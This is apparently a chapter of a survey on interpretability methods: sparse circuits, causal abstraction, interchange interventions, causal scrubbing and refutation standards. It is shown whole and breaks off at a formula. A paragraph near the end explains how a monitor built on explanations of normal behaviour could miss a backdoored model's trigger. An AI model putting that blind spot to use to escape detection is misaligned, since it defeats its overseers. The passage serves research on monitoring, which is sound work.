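### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so the nodes can be single neurons and channels, and each edge is one nonzero weight. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation over the training data. These circuits were about one-sixteenth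 the size of those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the circuit, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which gives the mark's type. A reader can follow every connection in this circuit, whereas the nodes of the indirect object circuit are entire heads with thousands of weights each.

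*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in a weight-sparse transformer can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

These sparse models are not the ones people use. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They also trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one and learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This is encouraging, but they tried it on only two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second.

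### From a subgraph to an explanation

Finding circuits has become fairly routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library. What these algorithms return is a scored list of nodes or edges, and Méloux and colleagues call this the "where" of an explanation. The "what" is the algorithm that those parts carry out, together with a mapping from their activations to its variables. In the toy network, the circuit $\{h_1\}$ is perfect under mean ablation, yet nobody can tell from it whether $h_1$ is positive for questions, for long sentences or for texts about rivers. (Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour, which makes even the "where" uncertain.)

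The roles in a circuit usually come from separate work. A feature's role is usually its label, so a circuit of features has every weakness of its labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically, because grouping them by hand is laborious.

The history of the indirect object circuit suggests that the roles assigned to heads are also less secure than the list of heads. Head 10.7 is still in the circuit, but researchers have replaced its label, "negative name mover", with a broader description. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on their altered sentences, where the stated algorithm should have failed. They found all the same heads, and 92% of the edges matched when "Mary" occurred twice.

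Identifying the roles of a circuit's parts is worth the effort because the roles let us predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges that determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. The roles are much more useful than a list of nodes and edges for predicting when this will go wrong. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It made this mistake even with all its other parts restored, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

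## Explanations as causal abstractions

The roles of a circuit's components together describe an algorithm, but researchers usually state it only in prose. A causal abstraction consists of an explicit algorithm and an alignment map. The algorithm is a causal graph whose nodes are variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier variables. The alignment map is a function from activations to values of those variables. With both, anyone can calculate what the network should output after a given change.

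*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a causal graph too, with a node for every activation. Its alignment divides the activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for activations the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a separate function maps the activations in its group to a value. Many different settings of those activations can map to the same value, so the algorithm can be much simpler than the network.

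### Intervening and translating

Let $L_i$ be the values of all the network's activations after an intervention $i$, and $H_j$ the values of all the algorithm's variables after an intervention $j$. The function $\tau$ translates activations into variable values, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. According to Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

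$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. To get the left side, intervene on the network and then translate the result. To get the right side, translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm. The two routes must lead to the same values.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The grouping of activations adds that information.

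Researchers rarely test every possible intervention and mostly use interchange interventions, which only combine values that occur on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the weaker relation defined by these interventions interchange abstraction. In a small enough network, researchers can test all of them. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input and 531,441 combinations with two sources. When they ran these interventions, the network and the algorithm always agreed.

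### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network computes $a + b + c$. One algorithm for this first computes $S = a + b$, and another first computes $T = b + c$. They give the same output on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by watching outputs. An interchange intervention can. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source input:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
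|---|---|---|
| Output on the base input | 6 | 6 |
| Intermediate value on the source input | $S = 4 + 5 = 9$ | $T = 5 + 7 = 12$ |
| Output on the base input with that value | $9 + 3 = 12$ | $1 + 12 = 13$ |

One network has two hidden units, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. Replacing $h_1$ with its value on the source input gives 12, so the first algorithm passes if the map pairs $S$ with $h_1$. The second algorithm can't be an abstraction of this network under any map from the hidden units. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden activations, but $T$ is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no function of those activations can recover $T$.

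A different network might copy $a$, $b$ and $c$ into three hidden units and add them up in one step. Replacing the first two units gives $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, and replacing the last two gives $1 + 5 + 7 = 13$. So both algorithms are exact abstractions of this network, even though most people would say it computes neither intermediate sum. Méloux and colleagues found that many algorithms can fit even one small network. Calling an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network is therefore a weaker claim than saying the network follows that algorithm.

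### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If $y_N(x_b, x_s)$ is the network's output on base input $x_b$ after the swap from source input $x_s$, and $y_A(x_b, x_s)$ is the algorithm's, then

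$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(x_b, x_s) \sim P}\big[\,y_N(x_b, x_s) = y_A(x_b, x_s)\,\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws the pairs. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

IIA depends heavily on the choice of pairs. With the source (4, 5, 6) instead of (4, 5, 7), both algorithms predict 12. A researcher who used only pairs on which the algorithms agree could wrongly match $T$ with $h_1$ in the two-unit network and still get an IIA of 100%. IIA also depends on the number of possible outputs, because a worthless explanation scores about 50% on a task with two equally likely answers.

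IIA also treats all errors alike. If the algorithm predicts 12, an output of 11 counts the same as an output of 500. Geiger and colleagues define a more general score that lets the researcher choose a measure of similarity, a distribution of interventions and a way of summarising the results. IIA uses exact agreement and averages the results, but someone worried about safety might prefer the worst case.

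### Distributed alignment search

So far each variable had its own hidden units, but a network can also spread $S$ and $c$ over the same two units:

$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c$$

If the output is $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, it still equals $S + c$. The hidden activations are (−0.6, 4.2) on the base input and (−0.2, 11.4) on the source input. Replacing only $h_1$ with its source value gives an output of 5.92, and replacing only $h_2$ gives 16.08. Neither matches the expected answer of 12, so a researcher who only tries single units would conclude that the network doesn't represent $S$.

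A distributed interchange intervention first changes the coordinates:

1. Rotate both activation vectors so that the first coordinate is $S$ and the second is $c$. The base becomes (3, 3) and the source becomes (9, 7).
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (9, 3).
3. Rotate back to the original coordinates, which gives (3, 9).
4. Let the network continue from there. The output is $-0.6 + 12.6 = 12$.

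In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by gradient descent. It minimises

$$-\sum_n \log p_N\big(y_A^{(n)} \mid x_b^{(n)}, x_s^{(n)}\big)$$

where $p_N$ is the probability that the network gives the algorithm's answer after the swap. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the search adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study by Wu and others with showing that the method works on large language models.

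The researcher still has to choose a layer and, in the basic version, the number of coordinates to swap. *PLOT* (2026) notes that locating a variable can therefore mean fitting many alignments at different places in the network. Because the search optimises agreement with the algorithm, a high score is informative only on inputs the search didn't use.

### One framework for many methods

Geiger and colleagues argue that much of the field already does causal abstraction under other names. The special cases they list include activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, steering, and causal scrubbing, which tests hypotheses by resampling activations.

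Causal mediation analysis, a common form of patching, measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through some component $Z$. In the two-unit network with $h_1 = a + b$, let $Z$ be $h_1$. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 7) raises the output from 6 to 16, a total effect of 10. Keeping the old input but giving $h_1$ its new value of 9 raises the output to 12, so the indirect effect is 6. Changing the input while holding $h_1$ at its old value of 3 raises the output to 10, so the direct effect is 4.

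Causal abstraction represents the proposed algorithm as a chain of three variables, input → $Z$ → output. The chain fits exactly if the direct effect is zero for every pair of inputs. It doesn't fit here, because $c$ affects the output through a path that bypasses $Z$.

The other translation is for LIME, which explains a model's behaviour near one input by fitting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to its outputs. Geiger and colleagues reduce both models to two variables, an input and an output. They measure similarity by the distance between the two models' outputs and average it over nearby inputs, weighting each equally. With these choices, their general score equals LIME's measure of fidelity. The score doesn't depend on the decision tree's inner nodes, so LIME would give the same explanation for two models that behave identically but work differently inside.

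The translations make it easier to see how little some methods claim. A chain through $Z$ shows that the effect passes through $Z$, but not what $Z$ computes. A sparse autoencoder offers new coordinates for the activations, and someone still has to propose an algorithm that uses them. (It also fits the framework only approximately, since Geiger and colleagues want coordinates that convert back without loss, and its reconstructions are inexact.)

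The unification also doesn't settle which score to use or which alignment maps to permit. Geiger and colleagues say the choice of score depends on the situation, so two researchers can describe their methods in the same language and still reach different verdicts. They avoid assuming that networks represent concepts linearly, and cite "onion" representations in small recurrent networks as a possible exception. They regard the choice of coordinates as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

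### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that experiments can't refute it if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, as tested by interchange interventions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
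- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate in a suitable layer, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on ordinary inputs, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It starts with coordinates chosen so that the value of any one of them identifies the whole input. One coordinate might be 0.17 for (1, 2, 3), 0.58 for (4, 5, 7), and a different number for every other input. Such coordinates exist because there are more real numbers than inputs and no two inputs have the same activations. The map assigns one of these coordinates to the variable $a + b$.

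An interchange intervention now replaces 0.17 with 0.58 in that coordinate and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. No real input produces this mixture, but it still identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to work out that the first algorithm would output 12. For the network to continue, the map must turn the mixture back into an activation vector, and the definition doesn't restrict which one. By the third assumption, some vector makes the rest of the network output 12. Uncountably many vectors do, so each mixture can be assigned a different one, which keeps the map invertible.

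Choosing a vector that leads to 13 makes the second algorithm fit instead. The map works as a lookup table and performs the algorithm's computation itself.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit network with $h_1 = a + b$, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations. It is more likely to apply to large models, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

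### Perfect scores on random networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used invertible neural networks for the non-linear maps. They tested the maps on the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave it to B", or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

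The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task, but the same trick probably explains the result. Swapping between sentences creates mixtures that no sentence produces, and the map can send each mixture to a vector that yields the right name.

Another experiment shows the problem more clearly because the right answer was known. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same result but suggest different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to use the first formula internally. With linear maps, the first algorithm had nearly perfect IIA and the second had about 0.75. In another network, trained to use the second formula, the results were reversed, and the first algorithm had about 0.65. With non-linear maps, the difference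 between the algorithms almost vanished in the first network and vanished entirely in the second.

The maps sometimes failed. In one task the network had to compare two pairs of vectors, and one proposed algorithm stored the first vector. For that algorithm, even non-linear maps scored around 50% on new inputs. They could fit a training set of 1,000 examples almost perfectly, but their accuracy on a training set of 1.28 million stayed below about 55%. A suitable map may exist, but it was apparently too complicated for the networks that had to learn it.

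### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This worked well in the experiment with the two formulas. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, too, IIA with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. But some representations may not be linear. Linear maps can handle the circle of weekdays, because a rotation can isolate the plane it lies in. "Onion" representations are a more serious problem. A researcher who allows only linear maps and finds no alignment can't tell whether the algorithm is wrong or the representation is non-linear.

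Penalising complex maps is less restrictive. During Pythia's training, the maps needed for perfect alignment became simpler, and eventually one or two layers were enough. This suggests reporting IIA for maps of increasing complexity, and doing the same for a random network as a control. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity an extra point of accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers working on probes faced the same trade-off for years and never resolved it.

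Testing the map on new inputs can expose one that works as a lookup table, but everything depends on what counts as new.

 

In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the most convincing reply because it separates the trained model from the random one without assuming that representations are linear. But it doesn't always pick out the right algorithm. In the experiment with the two formulas, the wrong algorithm also scored well on inputs the map had never seen.

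### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even restricting the maps to linear ones isn't safe. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second determines the verb, which is plural if the activation is positive. This second activation is −1 in every test sentence, because all the subjects are singular.

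An invertible linear map can define a coordinate that depends only on the first activation, but editing it changes both activations equally. For "The man next to the counter", swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman raises both activations by 2. The second goes from −1 to 1, so the network continues with "are". Gender then appears to control the verb's number, although the network never uses gender.

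A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so in this example it can raise the second activation by at most 1, to the borderline value of 0. That makes rotations safer, but the paper also proves a version of its result for them under stricter assumptions.

The researchers found such "parasite features" in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, swaps along the coordinate they found made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. That algorithm is implausible, but their second example is an algorithm for addition that researchers had proposed. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits and carry a one. Replacing the carry with its value from a run on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Mueller and colleagues had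 found no rotation that isolates this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the linear map, which makes the method slightly more flexible, produced an alignment with high accuracy.

Two checks suggest that this alignment is spurious. First, within the plane that the map found, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its verb form. Second, when the researchers removed the whole plane from the model's activations, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the plane, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model uses the plane to carry the one.

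## Three causal tests that accept different explanations

A causal test can accept the wrong algorithm because the alignment map is too flexible, but the result also depends on the choice of test. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared three tests of the same kind of explanation, which consists of a small graph and a map from its nodes to the network's that keeps connected nodes connected. The tests differ only in how they define "correct", but they accept different explanations.

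Here is an example adapted from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A network reads three numbers and answers yes or no. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D computes the answer from A, B and C. Someone proposes this explanation:

- A′ is true if the first number is above 3.
- B′ is true if the second number is above 3.
- D′ answers yes if A′ or B′ is true.

C has no counterpart, which amounts to a claim that C doesn't matter.

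### Comparing outputs after a swap

The first test underlies interchange intervention accuracy. It makes the same swaps in the network and in the explanation's graph, using a separate source input for each swapped node, and compares the two outputs.

On the base input (1, 2, 9), both graphs should output no. If A takes its value from (5, 0, 4), A′ becomes true and the explanation's output changes to yes, so the network's output should change too.

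The test doesn't require knowing how A encodes "above 3", because running both graphs on the same source input produces matching values. But without a translation between A and A′, the test can compare only the final answers. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish a full causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate values to match.

Published definitions differ on whether to compare intermediate values. Mueller and colleagues call an algorithm an abstraction of a model if the outputs match after every pair of corresponding swaps. The "interchange abstraction" in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* restricts the interventions in a similar way but still compares the intermediate values.

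Early versions of the test swapped one node at a time, which let some false explanations pass. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, five nodes each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network takes a majority vote. According to a false explanation, two of the nodes check only "at least 5", two check only "at most 10", one checks both, and the output is yes if at least four checks succeed. Swapping one node never exposes the mistake, but swapping two can. Suppose the input is 1, and both "at least 5" nodes are given the values they would have on the input 7. The explanation then predicts yes because four checks succeed, but the network outputs no because only two of its five nodes vote yes. The current versions of all three tests reject such explanations.

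### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing intervenes only on the network. The explanation determines which replacements should make no difference, and the algorithm makes as many of them as it can at once. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input and compute the explanation's values on it.
2. Look at each node that feeds the output. If the explanation includes that node and its connection to the output, draw a new input on which its counterpart has the same value. Otherwise give the node its value on a random input.
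3. For each node that the explanation includes, repeat step 2 with the nodes that feed it, using the new input as the reference, until the process reaches the network's inputs.
4. Compute the output from this mixture.
5. Average the outputs over many reference inputs, and compare the result with the network's ordinary average.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). A′ is also true on (8, 0, 4), so A's first number can come from that input. Its second and third numbers can come from any input, since A′ ignores them. B gets a different mixture, and C gets an arbitrary value. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs yes.

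Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a recursive series of interchange interventions on every connection in the network. An ordinary circuit test replaces activations only outside the circuit, whereas scrubbing also replaces activations inside it.

To mix so many inputs, the algorithm in effect splits the graph into a tree. Suppose an input node P feeds Q and R, Q also feeds R, and both Q and R feed the output. In the ordinary graph, Q has only one value per run, so the output can depend on at most two different inputs. The tree has a separate copy of the nodes for each of the three paths from P to the output. The copy of Q that feeds the output can therefore have a different value from the copy that feeds R, so the output can depend on three inputs.

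This can take a lot of computation. Ten layers of two nodes, each connected to both nodes in the next layer, have 1,024 paths from input to output, and twenty layers have over a million. For either of the other tests, the time for one run grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They scored each explanation on a scale where 100% means the scrubbed model has the same loss as the original, and 0% corresponds to the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers. They first claimed that three attention heads pass on the important information, then added claims about where those heads get it. The explanation scored 88% with details about one group of heads, 84% with details about another, and 72% with both. Including both lowered the score because a more specific explanation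 allows more replacements and so has more chances to fail.

Another test case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored only 35%. Allowing the relevant heads to compare three consecutive tokens, among other changes, raised the score to 86%.

It is hard to say whether 86% is good. In a later comment, one of the Redwood Research team regretted having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. According to another comment, Buck Shlegeris thinks the method had few followers partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thinks they look bad because they are bad. Later methods kept the resampling but simplified the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes them as testing whether a path matters for the task, without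 testing what its nodes represent.

### Checking one step at a time

The third test, locally consistent abstraction, uses an explicit map $\tau$ from the network's activations to the explanation's values. Let $z$ be the activations that feed some node, $f_{\text{net}}$ the function by which the network computes that node, and $f_{\text{exp}}$ the corresponding function in the explanation. The test requires

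$$\tau\big(f_{\text{net}}(z)\big) = f_{\text{exp}}\big(\tau(z)\big)$$

for every node in the explanation. Suppose A is 2.0, B is −1.5, and the map translates positive numbers as true. One route lets the network compute D from these activations and C. The other translates them first and computes "true or false", which gives yes. The network's answer should be yes as well.

An explanation passes if any map satisfies the equation, so researchers can learn the map. But the map for the output is fixed and must leave the answer unchanged. Otherwise, it could turn every answer into the same value, and an explanation that explains nothing could pass.

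A valid map can exist but be too hard for anyone to find. For example, the network might scramble its input with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert, while the explanation keeps the input unscrambled.

Jenner proposed the underlying idea earlier in *Research agenda*, which points out that a complete copy of a computation always passes. *Research agenda* therefore also asks for abstractions that are small and useful for predicting something of interest. Being small or useful doesn't help an explanation pass any of the three tests.

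### Five cases that separate the tests

Jenner and colleagues discuss five kinds of explanation on which the tests disagree:

| Explanation | Comparing outputs | Causal scrubbing | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents inner workings for a constant output | Accepts | Accepts | Usually rejects |
| Copies the input at every node | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Names one of two identical mechanisms | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
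| Makes errors that cancel on average | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Runs a chaotic simulation at lower precision | Very wrong | Very wrong | Nearly right |

Suppose a network outputs 7 whatever its input, and one of its nodes records whether the input is odd. An explanation claims that the node records whether the input is prime and that the final step ignores it. No swap changes the network's output or the explanation's, so the explanation passes the first two tests. It fails the local test, which requires a map from "odd" to "prime", because 7 and 9 are both odd but only 7 is prime. The local test is less reliable if the node stores the whole number, since the map can then compute whether that number is prime.

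In the second case, every node of the explanation stores the values that feed it, so the final node holds the whole input. Causal scrubbing may replace an activation only with one from an input that gives the same stored values. Only the original input does, so the algorithm changes nothing and the explanation gets a perfect score. The explanation fails the other tests because its output differs from the network's. If a network adds 2 and 3, it outputs 5, while the explanation outputs the pair (2, 3).

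A slightly different explanation would pass the output comparison. The network computes $h_1 = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Suppose the explanation is that $h_1$ stores $a$ and $b$ separately and the last step adds all three numbers. The outputs match after every swap of $h_1$. The explanation fails the local test because no map can recover the pair from $h_1$: (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give $h_1 = 3$.

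*Duplicate mechanisms.* A network runs two copies of the same circuit and averages their results, but the explanation mentions only the first copy. Both copies give 4 on one input and 10 on another. If the network runs on the first input but the first copy takes its value from the second, the network outputs 7 and the explanation predicts 10. Causal scrubbing treats the second copy as irrelevant and may replace its 4 with 10, which also changes the output to 7. The local test accepts the explanation if both activations come from the same input, because the average of 4 and 4 equals the first copy's result, but it can detect the mistake if they come from separate inputs.

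Drawing separate inputs doesn't always expose a false explanation. Suppose $p$ and $q$ both copy the input $x$, a third node computes $p - q$, which is 0 on every real input, and someone claims that this third node is constant. Taking $p$ from the input 7 and $q$ from the input 3 gives 4, but the map can translate 4 as 0, and the local test never passes the 4 on to later nodes. An interchange intervention does pass it on, so it exposes the error if the output depends on that node. Causal scrubbing would miss the error by default, because it takes the values of all of a node's irrelevant inputs from the same random input.

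The fourth disagreement comes from causal scrubbing's use of averages. If a network outputs 1 on half of its inputs and −1 on the other half, an explanation in which the input doesn't matter allows the algorithm to shuffle the outputs. The average stays at 0, although half of the outputs are now off by 2. Comparing averages avoids the need to explain random variation in the output, but it can also hide systematic errors.

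The score can even be too high. Redwood Research points out that sampling two correlated terms separately can reduce harmful noise. If two noise terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4, but sampling them independently reduces it to 2. The scrubbed model may then outperform the original, which can offset a mistake elsewhere in the explanation. Leaving out parts that counteract a heuristic, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, can also inflate the score.

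In the last case, the network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation does the same with 32-bit numbers. Suppose rounding adds an error of about $2^{-24}$ at each step, and each step doubles any existing error. After 24 steps, the first rounding error alone has grown to about 1, but the 24 local errors add up to only about 0.0000014. The explanation fails causal scrubbing because two starting positions can be equal at 32 bits but different at 64, and the simulations from them drift apart. The local test seems right for learning what the program does at each step, but wrong for predicting where the pendulum ends up.

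### Which results follow from which

An explanation that is a full causal abstraction also passes the output comparison, because that test uses only some of the interventions in the definition and checks only their final effects. It also passes the local test, which amounts to setting all of a node's inputs and checking that node's value. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably no other implications between the tests, though they haven't written out a counterexample for every pair.

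This seems too pessimistic about causal scrubbing, at least if a full causal abstraction has to hold for every value an activation could take. Then each step is correct for any mixture of inputs that reaches it. We can work up the tree from the inputs to show that every node in the explanation keeps the value it had on the reference input, so the output can't change. A counterexample would need a weaker definition, such as one that covers only the activations that swaps on the unsplit graph can produce.

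The local test also guarantees that the whole computation matches if every step matches exactly on all possible inputs. The disagreements arise because researchers test a limited set of activations and tolerate small errors.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines a stricter test, related to the local one, that requires every step of the algorithm to correspond to a piece of the network that uses only that step's inputs. Some full causal abstractions fail it. Suppose two activations, $n + x$ and $n - x$, jointly represent a variable, and the map takes their average, $n$. The algorithm can compute this variable without $x$, because $x$ cancels. But any piece of the network that computes the two activations must use $x$, which may be another of the algorithm's variables. The paper leaves open whether any abstractions that are useful in practice are of this kind.

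### Objections from a commenter

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post disagreed that splitting the graph into a tree makes causal scrubbing stricter, and argued that it mainly allows more precise hypotheses. For example, a researcher can claim that a head in the first layer matters to one head in the second layer and to nothing else. On the unsplit graph, replacing the first head's output changes what every later head receives, so the replacement can't test that claim directly.

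I think both descriptions are correct. Splitting the graph makes new claims possible, but it also produces new mixtures of inputs for old claims, and an explanation can fail on these.

The commenter also argued that the ban on replacements that change the explanation's values isn't essential, and that nobody had yet written up a version without it. Such a version would require predicting how the output should change, so the explanation that copies its input would presumably fail. Its perfect score is due more to the current algorithm than to the general approach.

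Finally, the commenter argued that the network's usual graph has no special status. Redwood's researchers often rewrite it, for example by splitting a head's output into a part they can describe and a remainder. Someone replying to the post accepted most of this but warned that if any rewrite with the same outputs is allowed, the hypothesis may no longer be a precise claim about the original computation.

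### Is a stricter test better?

Researchers could require an explanation to pass all three tests, or demand a full causal abstraction on the split graph. But stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find, and may force them to include more of the network. Researchers hope that an explanation that passes stricter tests will also hold on unfamiliar inputs, but Jenner and colleagues say that nobody really knows how far this is true.

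Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency in its standard. It allows a replacement only if the explanation's values are exactly equal, yet it accepts explanations that recover only part of the performance. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, exact equality may also leave almost no replacements to test.

The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to edit activations needs to know how the edits affect the output, which is a good reason to test the effects of interventions on the whole network. It is much less clear which test is best for predicting behaviour on new inputs.

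A strict test can even be harmful when the aim is to detect anomalies. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a trigger word appears. A monitor could use an explanation of the normal behaviour and raise an alarm whenever that explanation stops fitting. If the test's artificial mixtures of activations set off the trigger mechanism, researchers would have to add that mechanism to the explanation. The explanation would then fit the triggered behaviour too, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

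It is also hard to decide which mechanisms matter when an explanation only has to cover a limited set of inputs. In the network with two identical circuits, an explanation that mentions only one of them describes a circuit that exists and predicts every output on real inputs. It fails only when someone changes one copy and not the other, which never happens in normal use. Jenner is confused about whether the second copy is "important for the output".

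The backup name movers in GPT-2 small raise the same problem. An explanation of how the model responds to damage has to include them. The case for including them is weaker if the explanation covers only what the intact model does on ordinary sentences, and a test that requires them is then testing a different claim.

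## What it takes to refute an explanation

Requiring GPT-2 small's backup heads may be unfair to an explanation of ordinary behaviour. A test can also err in the other direction and accept explanations that are false. Before a failed test can count against an explanation, or a passed one in its favour, three conditions have to hold:

1. The claim excludes something, so at least one possible result is incompatible with it.
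2. The test could have failed. If the claim were false, a different result would have been likely.
3. The researcher chose the inputs, the ablation, the output measure and the permitted alignment maps beforehand.

Almost no result could refute the claim "This head plays a part in choosing 'Mary'", because removing nearly any head changes the logits a little. The claim "Removing this head shrinks the logit gap between the names by at least 10%" is easier to test, since any smaller effect would refute it.

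Even a claim that rules out a lot can be tested on examples that wouldn't show it was wrong. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head detects repeated names, and tests this on the standard sentences for the indirect object task. These all repeat a name, so a head that responds to any name would pass too. Sentences with three different names could refute the claim, because a head that detects repeated names shouldn't respond to them.

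Choices made before an experiment matter because no experiment tests an explanation by itself. The prediction that GPT-2 small should switch to "John" after a swap also depends on the researcher having swapped the right activations and on nothing later in the model compensating for the change, which is called self-repair. If the model still answers "Mary", the researcher can keep the algorithm and blame one of these assumptions. Sometimes that is correct, since self-repair hides the effects of some heads. But a researcher who can pick a new map between the algorithm and the activations after every failure never has to give up the algorithm.

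### Searching until something passes

Suppose a researcher proposes a false algorithm and tries 1,000 alignment maps, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

and on average ten will pass. The best of them looks like strong evidence if the paper doesn't mention the others, since a single map chosen in advance would have failed 99% of the time. The algorithm excludes as much as it did before the search, but the test can hardly fail any more.

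One remedy is a stricter test. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 1%, each map would have to pass a test that a false map passes only once in 100,000 tries. Retesting on new inputs is often easier. Each of the ten lucky maps again has a 1% chance of passing, so the probability that any of them survives is about 10%. A second retest lowers it to about 0.1%.

Neither remedy is reliable for maps found by gradient descent. The search moves through a continuous range of maps towards those that pass, so there is no definite number of attempts to count. New inputs don't always help either, because a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself, which is why there is a theorem that any algorithm can be made to fit by some map. A more general check is to run the whole search on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism and see whether the search still finds it.

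### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstractions have all yielded plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

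The paper proposes to apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it. If $T$ is the score of the resulting explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

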